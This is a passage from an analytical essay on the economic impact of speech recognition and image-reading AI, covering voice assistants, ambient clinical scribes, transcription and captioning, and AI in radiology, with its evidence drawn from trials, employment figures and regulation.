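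Voice shopping also suffered because listening is slow. A screen shows a dozen products, prices and ratings at a glance, and the buyer can spot a mistake before paying. Business Insider describes an Echo owner who had to listen to two minutes of product description to make sure Alexa had picked the right dishwasher tablets. Better speech recognition doesn't shorten the description. A buyer who skips it risks paying for the wrong thing, and ordering on a phone takes only a few taps.

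Timers and music avoid nearly all of these difficulties. The request is short, the speaker needs at most a connection to one music account, and the owner hears at once if something went wrong. A mistake wastes a few seconds. Free hands also matter most for these tasks, since people often set timers while cooking.

### Value that does not show up as revenue

Amazon responded to the reports of losses by saying that customers used hundreds of millions of its devices, and that it knew "no greater measure of success". A serious economic argument supports this response, since a product that earns its maker little can still give its users a large consumer surplus.

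One way to measure that surplus is to offer people money to give up the product for a month and see how much they demand. Good estimates of this kind are lacking for voice assistants, and prices are of little help. In Japan, for example, Amazon's new assistant, Alexa+, will cost 3,000 yen a month after an introductory period, but Amazon Prime members get it at no extra charge, so their use of it doesn't show that they would pay for it.

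If each Siri request saves five seconds compared with tapping on the screen, 2.5 billion requests a day save about 1.3 billion hours a year, worth roughly $13 billion at $10 an hour. This is more than twice what Amazon lost on devices in an average year between 2017 and 2021, so a product can lose billions and still be worth having. But the saving per Apple device is only half an hour, or about $5, a year, and the total is roughly 0.01% of world output. The five seconds is a guess, and failed requests waste time, but even a figure ten times as high would not make the assistant a game changer.

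Some users gain far more than the average. For a person who is blind or cannot use their hands, the alternative to speaking may be a much slower tool or asking someone else for help. Being able to turn on a light, call a relative or start an audiobook without help is worth more than saving five seconds. Gianmaria Visconti, Amazon's regional manager for Alexa, said at the Japanese launch that most AI products require people to take out a phone and use an app, which is not easy for everyone in a household. He was there to sell the product, but the point holds for many old people and small children. This benefit would not show up in Amazon's accounts or in a national average.

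### The assistants of late 2026

Both companies have since rebuilt their assistants around large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but it took them a long time. Amazon demonstrated a conversational Alexa in September 2023 but did not release it. Former employees told Goldman that the model made things up and was unreliable at operating other software, including the controls for lights and thermostats that the old rules already handled. Amazon said their account was dated. Apple announced a better Siri in 2024, failed to deliver the features it had advertised and settled a class-action lawsuit, according to Thurrott's *What If Siri … Just Worked?*. It then used Google's Gemini model to rebuild Siri, and the new version reached iPhones in September 2026.

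The new versions can do more. Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* repeated a set of demonstration requests from 2018. The new Siri handled one for a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office", a phrase the old one had always failed on. In Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?*, the reviewer asked Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, asked which others were set around that time, and then told it to turn those on too. Siri did, but the reviewer found a couple of its most heavily promoted features still disappointing. Herrera reports mixed reviews overall and places Siri well behind the leading chatbots.

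It is harder to tell whether people have changed their habits. Amazon (2026) says that hundreds of millions of customers use the new Alexa, talk to it two to three times as much and ask for more complex things. It gives no breakdown by task, so the increase in talking could partly reflect longer conversations about simple things such as the weather. Amazon's figures for Japan are more specific, but they describe the old Alexa, because Alexa+ was only just being introduced there. A Japanese report on the launch, *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), lists nearly 30 billion exchanges in three years and, in the latest year alone, more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions and 520 million hours of music. People used the old Alexa heavily, and largely for lights, air conditioning and songs. In Spain, where Alexa+ was already available, Europa Press' *Un año de Alexa en España* (2026) drew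 on Amazon's review of the year and highlighted users' questions about the ages of Shakira and Cristiano Ronaldo. This is publicity rather than a survey, but the old Alexa could have answered those questions too.

Shopping, the original goal, has the most impressive figures, but they do not show that voice shopping has become popular. Constantin (2026) reports in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the past year, and that American customers who use it spend 50% more per order than those who do not. However, Alexa for Shopping is Amazon's general shopping assistant, and the company does not say how many of these customers spoke to it. The higher spending may just mean that people use the assistant for larger purchases.

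Some of the competition now comes from personal agents, which are assistants that carry out whole tasks through a user's accounts. One example is Meta's Muse, and Meta says shopping is already its most common use. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, told investors that Siri is "primarily request-based today". Speech is just one way to give an agent instructions. Users can speak or type to ChatGPT and Gemini, but a chatbot's total user count does not show how many people talk to it.

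### Was hearing or understanding the bottleneck?

Around the end of 2014, the journalist Jack Clark predicted in *Speech Recognition Is About To Get Frighteningly Good* that there would be voice-activated shopping assistants and computers adept at "hearing, understanding and anticipating" what people say. A reader objected in the comments that even perfect speech recognition would not solve the problem of understanding language. The history of Alexa and Siri supports this objection. The reader also claimed that software could never learn language from patterns in data, which large language models have since disproved.

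A simple model shows why it matters which step is weakest:

chance of a useful result = chance of hearing correctly × chance of understanding what was heard × chance of carrying it out

As a made-up example, an assistant might hear a moderately difficult request correctly 90% of the time and get the next two steps right 70% and 80% of the time. The result is then useful about half the time. Raising hearing accuracy to 99% improves this only to 55%, whereas raising the second step to 95% improves it to 68%. For a timer, the last two steps were already close to 100%, so users got nearly the full benefit of better hearing. That may be why timers were among the few uses that flourished.

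The rise of ChatGPT also suggests that an assistant's command of language matters more than its speech recognition. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people had to type to it, while Amazon had microphones in hundreds of millions of devices. The public still took to ChatGPT, which had a far better command of language, and Amazon had to rebuild its voice assistant. The comparison is imperfect because many people wanted help with writing, which suits a keyboard. The new Siri provides better evidence because its language understanding improved more than its dictation. *The New Siri AI*, a review of the test version, found Apple's dictation still "a bit behind", yet the language model could make sense of most requests. A model that uses context can often recover the meaning from a faulty transcript, so an assistant may not need to recognize 99% of the words correctly.

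Recognizing speech was an obstacle in noisy places, and Ng said he would not even try to dictate a text message in a noisy car. It is still an obstacle for people whose speech the software transcribes badly. For most requests in a quiet home, understanding and carrying out the task held assistants back for longer than recognizing the words did. Carrying out the task also depends on other companies' consent. Amazon blocked Muse from its site in September 2026, so Muse cannot place an order there however well it understands the request.

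## Speech transcription in clinics, courts and captions

In medicine, law and broadcasting, the transcript is the product, whereas Alexa used one only to interpret its owner's requests. People typed these transcripts for a living long before software could. Jobs, prices and working hours in these fields therefore show fairly directly what better speech recognition has changed.

### From a conversation to a doctor's note

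Doctors have to write a note about every visit. In the United States this takes an average of 2.3 hours for every eight hours of patient care, according to *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026). An ambient scribe is software that listens to the visit and drafts the note. The doctor gets the patient's consent and starts a recording, usually on a phone. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, and a large language model picks out the medically relevant details and writes them up under the usual headings. The doctor then corrects the draft and signs it.

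Only the transcript step is machine perception. A perfect transcript of a fifteen-minute visit would be some 2,000 words of symptoms and small talk, which no colleague would want to read. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of a patient who reports chest pain, talks about a grandchild's soccer match, and minutes later mentions being short of breath. The language model has to connect the two symptoms and leave out the soccer match. The need for this step helps explain why ambient scribes spread several years after the parity announcements. The software company Nuance, which Microsoft later bought, launched its scribe DAX in 2020 with human reviewers who finished each note. It offered a version without them only in 2023, after GPT-4 appeared.

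### What the trials found

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomised trial, which ran at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), for two months from November 2024. The trial assigned 238 doctors to DAX, a rival product called Nabla, or their usual way of working. Doctors with Nabla cut their writing time by 9.5% relative to the control group, while DAX made no clear difference. According to UCLA Health's press release, *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, Nabla users went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49. The control group also got 18 seconds faster, so the net gain was 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes a day for a doctor who writes twenty notes.

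The effect was small partly because doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, and the trial averaged over all visits. If the whole gain came from the visits with a scribe, Nabla saved nearly 80 seconds per visit where it was used.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports much higher use in a trial at the University of Wisconsin. All 66 volunteers received a scribe called Abridge, in three waves assigned at random. After excluding a few extreme readings, the researchers found that the scribe saved about 20 minutes of note-writing per eight-hour day. The UW School of Medicine and Public Health announced a saving of 30 minutes. Work outside normal hours fell by about 11 minutes, which could be due to chance.

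Rotenstein and colleagues studied a far larger sample but did not assign scribes at random. They followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems and compared changes in working time between the 1,809 who received a scribe, mostly at their own request, and those who did not.

| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Five health systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 238 | 66 | 8,581 |
| Assignment | random | random order | mostly own choice |
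| Products | DAX, Nabla | Abridge | Ambience, DAX, Abridge |
| Use of the scribe | 30–34% of visits | 71% of notes (median) | a third of adopters used it in at least half of visits |
| Time on notes | Nabla −9.5%, DAX no clear change | −20 minutes a day | −16 minutes per 8 scheduled hours |

The effect on doctors' wellbeing looks larger than the effect on their time. In Wisconsin, 35% of practitioners reported high work exhaustion with the scribe, compared with 56% without it. At UCLA, exhaustion fell by 0.32 points on a four-point scale among DAX users, who had saved no measurable time, and by 0.23 among Nabla users, though the Nabla result could be chance. Doctors may care less about saving time than about looking at the patient instead of the screen. But everyone in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, and people who have been waiting for a tool may rate their work more favorably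 once they get it. The same doubt applies more strongly to an earlier study without a control group, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, in which burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in thirty days.

UCLA's doctors reported that clinically significant mistakes occurred "occasionally", most often missing information or a wrong pronoun, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. Omissions are hard to catch because the draft still reads smoothly. Brady (2026), in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts*, warns that such errors can lead to medical mistakes and lawsuits. In Wisconsin, 7,966 notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy under automated grading, but a rare note with a dangerous error would barely change that average. Machine-drafted notes also tend to be longer, according to studies summarised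 in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, so some of the time saved in writing them may be lost when the next doctor reads them.

### Why saved minutes rarely become extra visits

At the rate Rotenstein and colleagues measured, a clinician with 24 scheduled hours a week would save 48 minutes a week, enough for two more short appointments, but adopters saw only about one more patient every two weeks, an increase of 1.7%. Clinics fix their schedules in advance, so a minute saved after each visit doesn't create a free slot, and none of the five health systems required doctors with a scribe to book more patients. Total time on the computer also fell by less than time spent on notes (13 minutes against 16), so doctors probably used part of the gain to answer messages and review test results. That may well be good for patients, but it isn't counted as output.

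The extra visits and any change in billing brought in an estimated $167 per clinician per month, and a licence can cost more than that. Sixteen minutes is about 3% of an eight-hour day, and doctors' earnings make up roughly 9% of American health spending. Even if every saved minute became useful work, the gain would therefore be at most around 0.3% of that spending, before subtracting the cost of the software.

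The clearest saving came where the machine replaced a paid worker. Before the trial, 250 clinicians at the Wisconsin hospitals had remote scribes, who listened in and wrote the notes. Afshar and Baumann report that the number of clinicians with remote scribes fell to 35 and that costs dropped by $4.4 million, or about $20,000 for each clinician who switched.

### Higher bills for the same care

American insurers pay more for a visit when the note documents a more complicated problem. An AI scribe that captures every condition the patient mentions can therefore raise the bill, even if the note is accurate and the doctor did nothing different.

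At the University of California, San Francisco, one of the five health systems, researchers compared 698 doctors who adopted scribes with 867 who did not. UCSF reports that adopters billed 5.8% more "relative value units", which determine how much insurers pay for a doctor's work, and that insurers did not reject more of their claims. That 5.8% is over three times the growth in visits that Rotenstein and colleagues found. The two studies cover different doctors, but the gap suggests that adopters also billed more per visit.

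The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit that evaluates medical software, brought hospitals and insurers together in January 2026. The resulting report, PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), concludes that these tools are already inflating medical spending. By October the institute had an example of one health system that took in $1,004 more per provider per month, according to Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*. A Blue Cross Blue Shield study put the extra cost of AI-assisted coding nationwide at $942 million through 2025, a figure that covers billing software as well as scribes, according to Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they’re losing the AI billing war*.

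Blue Cross Blue Shield is a federation of insurers, so it has an interest in a high figure. An earlier analysis, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, found that hospitals recorded more complications without providing the extra treatment one would expect, but it inferred the role of AI from what vendors and hospitals said about their software. The AHA, which lobbies for hospitals, calls such claims unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) and points out that patients are getting older. Bills were indeed rising before AI scribes existed. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reported that both sides in PHTI's group agreed that billing had intensified, especially in 2025, but that good data for that year were still missing.

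If the insurers are even partly right, hospitals gain at the expense of people who pay premiums, without providing more care. PHTI notes that some insurers have responded by cutting payments to all providers. These cuts also affect doctors who have no scribe, which gives them a reason to buy one.

### Typists, court reporters and the price of an hour

Before ambient scribes, many doctors dictated their notes and a medical transcriptionist typed them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 105,000 medical transcriptionists in 2008, 57,000 in 2016 and roughly 50,000 in 2023. Nearly half the jobs had disappeared by 2016, the year Microsoft announced parity, and the decline then slowed.

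Speech recognition contributed to the early losses, since hospitals used it for dictation long before 2016 and had transcriptionists correct the output. But much of the work moved to doctors, who could type notes or fill in templates in the electronic health records that a 2009 law subsidised. Hospitals also sent some work to cheaper typists in countries such as India. The Wisconsin trial gives an idea of what had replaced typists by 2024. Of its 66 practitioners, 55 typed notes, 56 used templates and 39 dictated to speech-recognition software, and most combined several methods.

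Transcription prices fell much further than employment. Among the services that Faria and colleagues compared in 2022, human transcription cost $75 per hour of audio and machine transcription about $2.90. In 2023 OpenAI began selling transcription with its Whisper model at 36 cents per hour of audio. If customers chose only on price and word error rate, almost nobody would still work as a transcriptionist. Those who remain mostly edit machine drafts or handle recordings where mistakes have serious consequences.

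Employment has held up better among court reporters. They take down every word on a shorthand machine and certify the transcript, which appeal judges rely on. American federal courts allow them to charge around $4 a page, and an hour of testimony fills perhaps 40 or 50 pages, so that hour's transcript costs roughly $160 to $200. The bureau's count of court reporters, which includes people who caption live broadcasts, has moved between about 15,000 and 21,000 since 2014 without a clear trend.

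Courts in many places cannot find enough reporters. The Los Angeles Superior Court has said that hundreds of thousands of hearings since 2023 went ahead with no word-for-word record because it lacked reporters, while California law barred electronic recording in most civil and family cases. For the people in those hearings, the alternative to an imperfect machine transcript was often no transcript. A lower error rate would not have removed the legal barrier, which the reporters' unions supported.

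### Captions

By contrast, cheap transcription mostly added captions where there had been none. A trained captioner for a live event commonly costs $100 an hour or more in the United States. For a deaf employee with two hours of meetings a day, that is about $50,000 a year, so most meetings went uncaptioned. Google released Live Transcribe, a free phone app that displays nearby speech as text, in 2019, and Zoom made automatic captions free for all its users in 2021.

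People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 263 million hours a year. If all of it contained speech, transcribing it would cost nearly $20 billion a year with human transcribers at $75 an hour, or about $95 million by machine at 36 cents an hour. No one would have paid $20 billion, so nearly all of this transcription is new. Most of its value is consumer surplus for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers and people who watch with the sound off.

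YouTube introduced automatic captions in 2009, and their quality was poor enough that deaf users came to call them "craptions". Even at a word error rate of 5%, captions for someone speaking at 150 words a minute contain seven or eight errors a minute. Hearing viewers can correct most of them by listening, but deaf viewers have only the text. The National Association of the Deaf sued Harvard and MIT in 2015 over online lectures with missing or unreliable captions, and both universities eventually agreed to provide accurate ones. Free captions clearly help where there would otherwise be none, but they leave viewers worse off when an institution uses them to avoid paying for better ones.

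### Misheard speakers and invented sentences

An average error rate can also hide differences between groups of speakers. In *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (2020), Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The gap persisted when both groups said the same phrases, which suggests that the systems handled Black speakers' pronunciation less well, probably because the training recordings included too few Black voices.

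More recent work suggests that suitable recordings can narrow such gaps. In 2025 the Speech Accessibility Project gave competing teams recordings of more than 500 people whose speech is affected by conditions such as Parkinson's disease. The best system reached a word error rate of 8.1%, and 12 of 22 teams did better than an off-the-shelf version of Whisper. Buyers still have to test a product on their own speakers. In the Wisconsin trial, 98% of patients preferred English and 88% were white, so its good accuracy scores are weak evidence of how well the product would work in a clinic where most patients speak with a foreign accent.

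Some transcription errors have no basis in the recording. Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time, choosing what is likely given the sound and the text so far. During a long pause, the sound provides little information, and the model may add plausible words that nobody said. Koenecke and a different group of colleagues tested this in *Careless Whisper* (2024) on 13,140 short recordings, many from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, such as references to violence. Word error rate barely reflects the problem, because it counts an invented sentence as a few added words. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* compared 20 speech models and found that even those with a low word error rate could produce dangerous inventions,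 which became more common the more the audio differed from the training data.

This matters for the scribes because the language model in the next step will treat an invented symptom as something the patient said. The Associated Press reported in October 2024, shortly before the UCLA trial began, that Nabla had built its scribe on Whisper and that it erased the original audio for data-safety reasons. A doctor who doubted a line in the note could check it only against memory. Abridge links statements in its drafts to the part of the conversation they came from, so a doctor can check a doubtful line in seconds but may not think to check an error that looks plausible.

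## Radiology

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, then report their findings to the doctor who ordered them. Their work seemed obviously suited to machine perception because the images are digital, and hospitals hold millions of them with a written diagnosis attached.

### Hinton's forecast

At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years, then added, "It might be ten years." *Why do we still have so many radiologists?* (Smith, 2025) gives the fullest wording of his prediction.

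In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been speaking only about image analysis (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). He now expects radiologists to work with AI and become more efficient. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the original speech, distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that machines would take over diagnosis from images, which was within his expertise, and his advice to stop training radiologists, which also depended on law, insurance and the rest of the job. At most, Hinton's correction makes the prediction defensible, but not the advice, because a hospital that had followed it would have run short of radiologists.

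### Ten years later

| United States | Latest figure |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists | about 10% more than ten years earlier |
| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
| Job postings | 7,469 in May 2026, including 1,470 open for more than 60 days |
| Training places | a record 1,208 in 2025 |
| Caseload | up 25% between 2018 and early 2025 |

Most of these figures come from Quiroz-Gutierrez. The number of training places comes from Deena Mousa's essay *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, first published in the magazine Works in Progress in 2025. Mousa also reports that radiologists' pay rose by 48% between 2015 and 2025. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the same years, so the real increase was about a tenth.

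By March 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorised 1,524 devices with AI, 76% of them for radiology, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). But Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% of radiologists used any AI, and a 2025 survey in which only 19% of those trying it reported a high degree of success.

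The employment figures rule out a collapse, but they have no comparison group. Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance, so demand for scans would probably have risen even without AI, and nobody knows how many radiologists hospitals would have hired without it.

Radiology is also a small part of the economy. The United States has roughly 40,000 radiologists, who earn about $23 billion a year in total. If a third of that pays for reading images, software that did all the reading for free would save around $8 billion, or 0.03% of American output. Even complete success in radiology, a famous test of whether machines replace skilled people, would hardly show up in national statistics.

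### How much of the job is reading?

A popular explanation for the survival of radiologists is that they do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and choosing how to scan each patient.

This explains why radiologists would still be needed if software read images perfectly, but not why the number of jobs grew. If software did all the reading and nothing else changed, hospitals could manage with 36% fewer radiologists. The number of cases would have to rise by 56% to keep all the current radiologists busy.

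The 36% may also be too low for the profession as a whole, because reading scans is nearly the whole job for radiologists who do it from home all day. A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work remotely and hardly speak to patients or other doctors. The share of radiologists who don't carry out procedures, such as guiding a catheter through a blood vessel using live images, also rose from a third in 2008 to a half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026).

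### What the software can read

Most radiology software looks for one finding in one type of image, such as a bleed on a head CT. A radiologist would need dozens of these programs to cover an ordinary day's work. Mousa notes that about 60% of products are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans.

This limit mattered a great deal in the first years, but it is easing. Blake describes an Aidoc product that checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software that finds several kinds of abnormality and is based on one large, broadly trained model.

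Software that checks for more conditions raises more false alarms. Aidoc reports an average specificity of 98% for the 11 newest of its 14 conditions. If the errors are independent, the chance that a healthy patient's scan raises no alarm is 0.98¹¹, or 80%, so about one healthy patient in five gets at least one false alarm. A radiologist has to check each one. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down for this reason.

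One of the more successful products, from Rad AI, avoids the problem by automating the writing. It drafts a report's conclusions from the findings the radiologist has dictated. The company's co-founder told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this saves close to an hour per shift. Rad AI expects its reporting software to reach 20% of the American market, or more than 80 million examinations a year, according to Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026). These figures come from the vendor, but they fit the experience with ambient scribes, where much of the benefit came from the language model.

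Software can also lose accuracy when it moves to a new hospital, by up to 20 percentage points according to Mousa, because scanners, settings and patients differ between hospitals. One radiologist told her about a program that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Developers often miss such errors because they test too narrowly. Of the 2024 products with a published number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital.

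*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on a large British study of Google's mammography software. The researchers first ran the software on 115,973 old mammograms from five screening services. It found 54.1% of the cancers that came to light over the next 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% against 95.2%). The researchers then ran it on new patients at 12 sites, without letting it influence the patients' care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the team had to reset the score at which the software flags a mammogram. A hospital can make that adjustment, but it needs local data and someone to keep checking the results.

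### Who signs the report

The FDA divides imaging software into two groups. Assistive software requires a doctor to read the scan and sign the report, and its makers only have to show that it performs as well as a product already on the market. Autonomous software works without the doctor, so its makers have to meet a much higher standard, including proof that it rejects images it can't handle. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, also discourage autonomy by paying for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) describes market research with a similar conclusion, that payment rules determine which imaging AI spreads.

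Malpractice insurers add another barrier. Mousa found standard contracts that cover only diagnoses a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer sells a clause titled "Absolute AI Exclusion". One reason for this caution is that a faulty program can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a careless doctor harms one patient at a time.

Requiring a doctor's signature greatly reduces the value of good software. If a doctor has to open every image anyway, a program that reads normal scans almost perfectly saves a few seconds per scan instead of the whole reading. This requirement best explains the near absence of unsupervised reading in American radiology. It can't be the only obstacle, because the European Union has allowed one product to report some chest X-rays on its own since 2022, and European screening programmes still complain of a shortage of radiologists.

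### Does faster reading create more scans?

When something gets cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that the total work increases. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, and something similar happened in radiology when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs, and that American use of imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Reports came back in half the time, so doctors ordered scans they would once have managed without.

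If AI halves the time it takes to read a scan, hospitals need to do twice as many scans to keep radiologists' reading hours steady. That could happen, but it is a poor explanation for the growth so far, because AI has not made reading much faster. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that a test of four commercial products found savings of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and only for some of the radiologists.

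The best evidence from daily practice at first seems to show a larger effect. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at an American hospital system as it introduced software for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The number of these scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while patient deaths and the time from order to diagnosis hardly changed.

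However, the total number of scans rose by only 16%. If each radiologist read almost twice as many, roughly 40% fewer radiologists must have been reading them, and those radiologists may have read less of something else. Ten scans a month is also a tiny part of a radiologist's workload. The study shows that hospitals can use such software for years without visible harm, but it is weak evidence that radiologists now get more done.

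### Mammography: a failure and a success

An earlier attempt to automate breast screening had disappointing results. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998, after trials in which doctors did better with it. Medicare paid extra for its use, and by 2010 the software was checking about 74% of American mammograms. Mousa describes an analysis of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, which found that clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies but did not detect more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

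Modern software has done much better in a stricter test. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk and sent it to one or two radiologists, who could also see the areas it had marked as suspicious.

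| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interim analysis found that the software cut the number of readings by 44%, which implies that only about one mammogram in ten still went to two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such trials, gives further interim figures for the first 80,033 women: doctors called back 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

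Cancers that appear between screenings matter most for judging safety, since they include those that the readers missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but did not show that it was better.

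It is also unclear how much the higher sensitivity helps patients. The published rates imply that radiologists with AI found about 338 cancers at screening, 76 more than the 262 found in the control group, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Some of the other 65 may have been slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused harm. Only longer follow-up can distinguish between these cases, and the trial hasn't yet shown that fewer women die.

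Still, this is some of the best evidence for machine perception. In a randomized comparison in ordinary clinics, the software saved a large amount of skilled work without raising the number of false alarms. The saving depends on the European practice of reading every mammogram twice. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop, and a similar saving would require the software to work alone.

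### Why doctors often gain little from AI predictions

If a machine reads better than most doctors, a doctor who can see the machine's answer should do better still. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 radiologists and 324 past cases from Stanford. Each radiologist judged chest X-rays under four conditions: the image alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's history, and with both. The combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists served as the correct answer.

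The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their judgements on average and made them about 4% slower. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI did not have, did improve their judgements. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions. This made them more accurate when the AI gave a disease a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one.

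To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

The odds are the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. Someone who reasoned perfectly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1, and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that was new to them. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The model fitted best on the assumption that the radiologists treated all of the AI's evidence as new, although the AI's prediction came from the same X-ray they had seen.

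A made-up example shows how both mistakes can occur together. A radiologist sees a faint white patch and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%. The AI bases its prediction on the same patch, and that prediction is four times as likely with pneumonia as without. Because the prediction adds no new information, the right answer is still 20%, but by the formula the radiologist moves to 30%. In the next case, the radiologist again starts at 20%, but the AI has detected something the radiologist overlooked, which makes pneumonia 20 times less likely. The right answer is now about 1%, but the radiologist lowers the estimate only to 12%.

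Other experiments have found that radiologists can also trust software too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2026 review, cites one in which radiologists received deliberately wrong suggestions about mammograms, and their accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. In the hospitals that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged in the first year and only 12% in the second. They may have learned that it was usually right, or they may have stopped checking carefully. A doctor can make both errors, trusting the software too little on average but still following it in the cases where it is wrong.

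Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is usually better to give a case either to the AI or to a doctor who doesn't see the AI's answer. The AI would read the X-rays for which its confidence was high, and doctors would read the rest. In their calculations, the most accurate division led to fewer serious errors than unassisted radiologists made and saved $4.90 of the roughly $10 that a reading costs. The experiment covered only two broad groups of findings, and the AI was an academic model from 2019, so these figures won't apply to every product. But they weaken the common assumption that involving a doctor is always safer. The cardiologist Eric Topol and the computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's designers, have since urged hospitals to divide the work this way, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

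### Where AI reads without a doctor

By late 2026 regulators had allowed a few products to do so, each for a narrow task:

| Product | Images | Approval | What it may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | photographs of the retina | United States, April 2018 | check adults for eye damage from diabetes |
| ChestLink | chest X-rays | European Union, 2022 | report X-rays with no abnormality |
| Vara | screening mammograms | European Union, September 2026 | report clearly normal mammograms |

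IDx-DR is used in eye medicine, not radiology, but it was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field. Its maker solved the insurance problem by agreeing to cover damage from the software's mistakes, as long as the clinic follows the instructions.

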